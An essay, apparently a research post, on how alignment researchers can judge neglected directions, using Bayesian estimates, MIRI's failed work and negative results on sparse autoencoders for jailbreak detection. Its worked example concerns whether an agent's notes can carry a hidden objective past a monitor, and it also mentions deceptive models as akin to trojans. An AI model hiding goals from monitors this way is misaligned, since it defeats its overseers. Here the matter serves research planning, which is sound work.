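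Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the work that had most excited its executive director, Nate Soares, had "largely failed". The aim was to find foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. Soares was unsure whether the work failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Someone with a similar idea now can learn that a capable group spent about three years on it, but cannot learn how likely the group would have been to succeed if the idea was sound.

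That likelihood matters a lot, because an unpublished attempt can be evidence for a direction as well as against it. In the example with an aim of 10, about 750 directions have had exactly one attempt, which failed. If an attempt reveals a good direction's worth 30 per cent of the time, about 109 of these (15 per cent) are good, compared with 2.4 per cent of untried directions. The people who made the attempt had some taste, and their choice of a direction is stronger evidence for it than one unreliable failure is against it. A direction with one failed attempt is less likely to be good than an untried one only if an attempt would reveal a good direction's worth more than 90 per cent of the time.

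Most unpublished failures are probably smaller than MIRI's. Library Learning Space (2024) reposted an article about a French survey in which 81 per cent of researchers in chemistry, physics, engineering and environmental sciences had produced relevant negative results. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that their field judges papers too much by whether a new method scores well, which makes research less efficient. Some alignment researchers do record their failures. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), an independent researcher on sabbatical described short projects that failed quickly but still offered lessons. Arb Research also tracks work that did not succeed, but it uses only public information and mostly leaves out drafts circulated privately.

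A direction can also stay empty because researchers lack access or computing power. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) described the cost of training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a network's internal activity into separate features, as a limit on research outside industry. They released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained SAEs, so that others could avoid that cost. Work on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, probably faces a similar barrier. Arb Research lists two outputs under alignment work at that stage and 16 under later training. Yet *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data cut one measure of misalignment from 45 to 9 per cent. That is an impressive effect for a direction with so little work, and the cost of the experiments may explain the lack of work more than researchers'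 opinions of the idea do.

Some directions that seem neglected are already being studied under another name. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that study the insides of language models, one from natural language processing and one from AI safety. The AI safety community often reinvented the other's methods and rediscovered its findings. Popular tutorials in mechanistic interpretability begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relies on them will miss several years of earlier work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAEs also build on decades of research into sparse coding.

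Stephen Casper gives more examples in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. Safety researchers wrote about "superposition" while others had been studying much the same thing as "entanglement" since at least 2012. He also argues that detecting a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a trojan makes a model act very differently when a trigger appears, whereas deception need not. So existing work under another name may cover only part of a direction.

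Finally, experienced people may have considered a direction, judged it poor and written nothing down. Such judgements are hard to document, but MIRI's 2020 update hints at them. It says that MIRI's research leaders were quite pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, but it doesn't go through the proposals. Other gaps may be deliberate. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher worried that people could identify dangerous topics by noticing what was missing from a public register of research, and that novices might then work on them. He thought a full register's drawbacks would probably outweigh its benefits, and preferred small grants for writing up negative results.

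### What a recorded failure adds

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an unusually informative failure in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious purposes, they should already let researchers do something new. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. The test included kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data.

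The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity with labelled examples. It performed almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

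A later researcher can see from this which task failed, how strong the competition was and which repairs the team had already tried. Smith and colleagues also say they could not settle whether the model represents harmful intent as a single concept. If it doesn't, the SAE could be working as intended. They found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, but still encouraged projects that find the cause of one known flaw and test a repair. Publishing the failure also allowed a reader to object that the comparison favoured the linear probe, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of what to look for, while an SAE has to find its features without labels.

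Other results make the openings left by Smith and colleagues seem narrower. They found SAEs useful for spotting faults in a dataset, but acknowledged that simpler methods might have done as well. In a parallel project, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had achieved similar results with simpler methods. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described the paper's results as substantially more negative than its own earlier ones. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this paper and the DeepMind project, so the two are not fully independent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

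Someone who now proposes an SAE-based detector for harmful prompts should expect it to perform worse than a linear probe. The results are weaker evidence about using SAEs to suggest hypotheses about puzzling behaviour, which Smith and colleagues still considered promising. If nobody had recorded the failure, people who later looked for research directions could not have told the two proposals apart.

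Experience from older fields can be just as useful. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so researchers learned to compare their methods with random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison for SAEs years after they became popular.

### Checking one direction

Suppose a researcher wants to study whether an AI agent's saved notes can carry a hidden objective from one work session to the next. This example and the multipliers below are invented. The direction opened about a year ago and she can find no papers on it, so she starts from the 7.6 per cent calculated above.

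Her own reason for interest comes from an unrelated project, where she saw an agent's notes change its later behaviour in a way that its instructions didn't explain. She thinks she would be three times as likely to see this if the direction were good as if it were not, so the odds triple and the chance that it is good rises to 20 per cent. She can count this evidence in full only because other researchers haven't seen it. If everybody in the field already knew about it, they would have weighed it too when they chose to work on something else.

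Next she searches for the idea under other names. Alignment researchers might call it hidden messages, while computer security specialists would call it a covert channel. She finds discouraging security results about how hard it is to close every such channel. She would expect to find such results 30 per cent of the time if the direction were good and 50 per cent if it were bad, so she multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Since finding discouraging results lowers her estimate, finding none would have raised it, and she would have multiplied the odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

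Next she writes to several mentors and to the people who wrote the nearest papers, asking whether they tried the idea, for how long and why they stopped. This can work even with secretive groups, since MIRI's 2018 announcement invited outsiders working on the same problems to get in touch. One student spent three weeks on the idea with a small model and got nowhere. She ignores this because, as Scher says, a failure is almost no evidence unless the people involved were competent to succeed. Two experienced researchers had dropped it because notes are readable text and an ordinary monitor would catch anything suspicious, so she halves the odds. She would have cut them further, but her starting figure already accounts for researchers' tendency to avoid bad directions.

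Based on their objection, she plans a six-week pilot to test whether an objective can survive in the notes when a well-built monitor finds nothing. Before starting, she writes down that she will stop unless this happens in at least a fifth of her trials. She builds the monitor first and makes it as strong as she can, because almost any idea would pass against a weak monitor. She estimates that a good direction would pass 60 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent.

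| Step | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the direction is good |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts in the year since it opened | – | 7.6% |
| Her own observation | 3 | 20% |
| Discouraging results under another name | 0.6 | 13% |
| Two experienced people dropped the idea | 0.5 | 7% |
| The pilot passes | 6 | 31% |
| The pilot fails instead | 0.44 | 3% |

If the pilot fails, she should stop and spend a day writing up what she tried. If it passes, the direction is still probably bad, but its 31 per cent chance of being good is about 13 times that of a randomly chosen untried direction in the original example.

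The pilot is worth running even though it would wrongly reject 40 per cent of good directions. Suppose she had many ideas, each with a 7 per cent chance of being good. Giving every idea a full attempt would take about 29 researcher-years for each good direction tried. If she ran pilots first, about one in seven ideas would pass. Finding one that passed would take roughly 0.9 researcher-years, and the full attempt would take two more. Since 31 per cent of those attempts would be at good directions, the total would fall to about nine researcher-years for each good direction tried.

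### Many small bets or more people on existing agendas

These figures support AE Studio's strategy of trying many approaches more strongly than the field's size does. Pilots take few resources, and a few successes can make up for many failures. Diversity also protects a field against shared mistakes. Smith and colleagues suspected that interpretability researchers had invested too much in SAEs, and they also doubted some of the alternatives, such as transcoders and crosscoders, because these are so similar to SAEs. MIRI drew a similar lesson from its own failure, and considered hosting more diverse approaches because it had become less sure which was best.

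But a small pilot often gives an ambiguous result. Smith and colleagues found their own results disheartening, but they changed course only because several other teams had found problems with SAEs on different tasks at about the same time. If ten teams had each run one pilot in a different new direction, each direction would have had only one team's results, which Smith and colleagues thought was not enough to justify changing course. This is the best argument for adding people to agendas that already show progress, where each new result helps researchers interpret the others and tools like Gemma Scope make the next experiment easier. Rzhetsky's defence of concentration in young fields supports the same policy.

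A recent experiment at Anthropic also suggests that persistence can matter more than a fresh idea. The company gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for reducing ten known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods from its automated researchers, AI systems that propose and test changes, outperformed the humans' methods. Giving the automated researchers the humans' ideas to start from didn't improve their results. But all ten failures already had benchmarks, so the experiment is weak evidence about directions where nobody yet knows what to measure. The result also weakens the case for adding people to established agendas, because AI systems may soon do much of the step-by-step improvement there.

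A pilot seems the better choice for a researcher with a specific reason to believe in a neglected idea. Someone whose only reason is that nobody is working on it would probably do more good on an agenda that is making progress. The choice is hardest for theoretical work that needs years to produce its first result. A good theory and a bad one may look alike after six weeks, so a pilot would barely change the estimated odds of success, and a funder would have to decide whether to commit to several years of work without a pilot to guide them.
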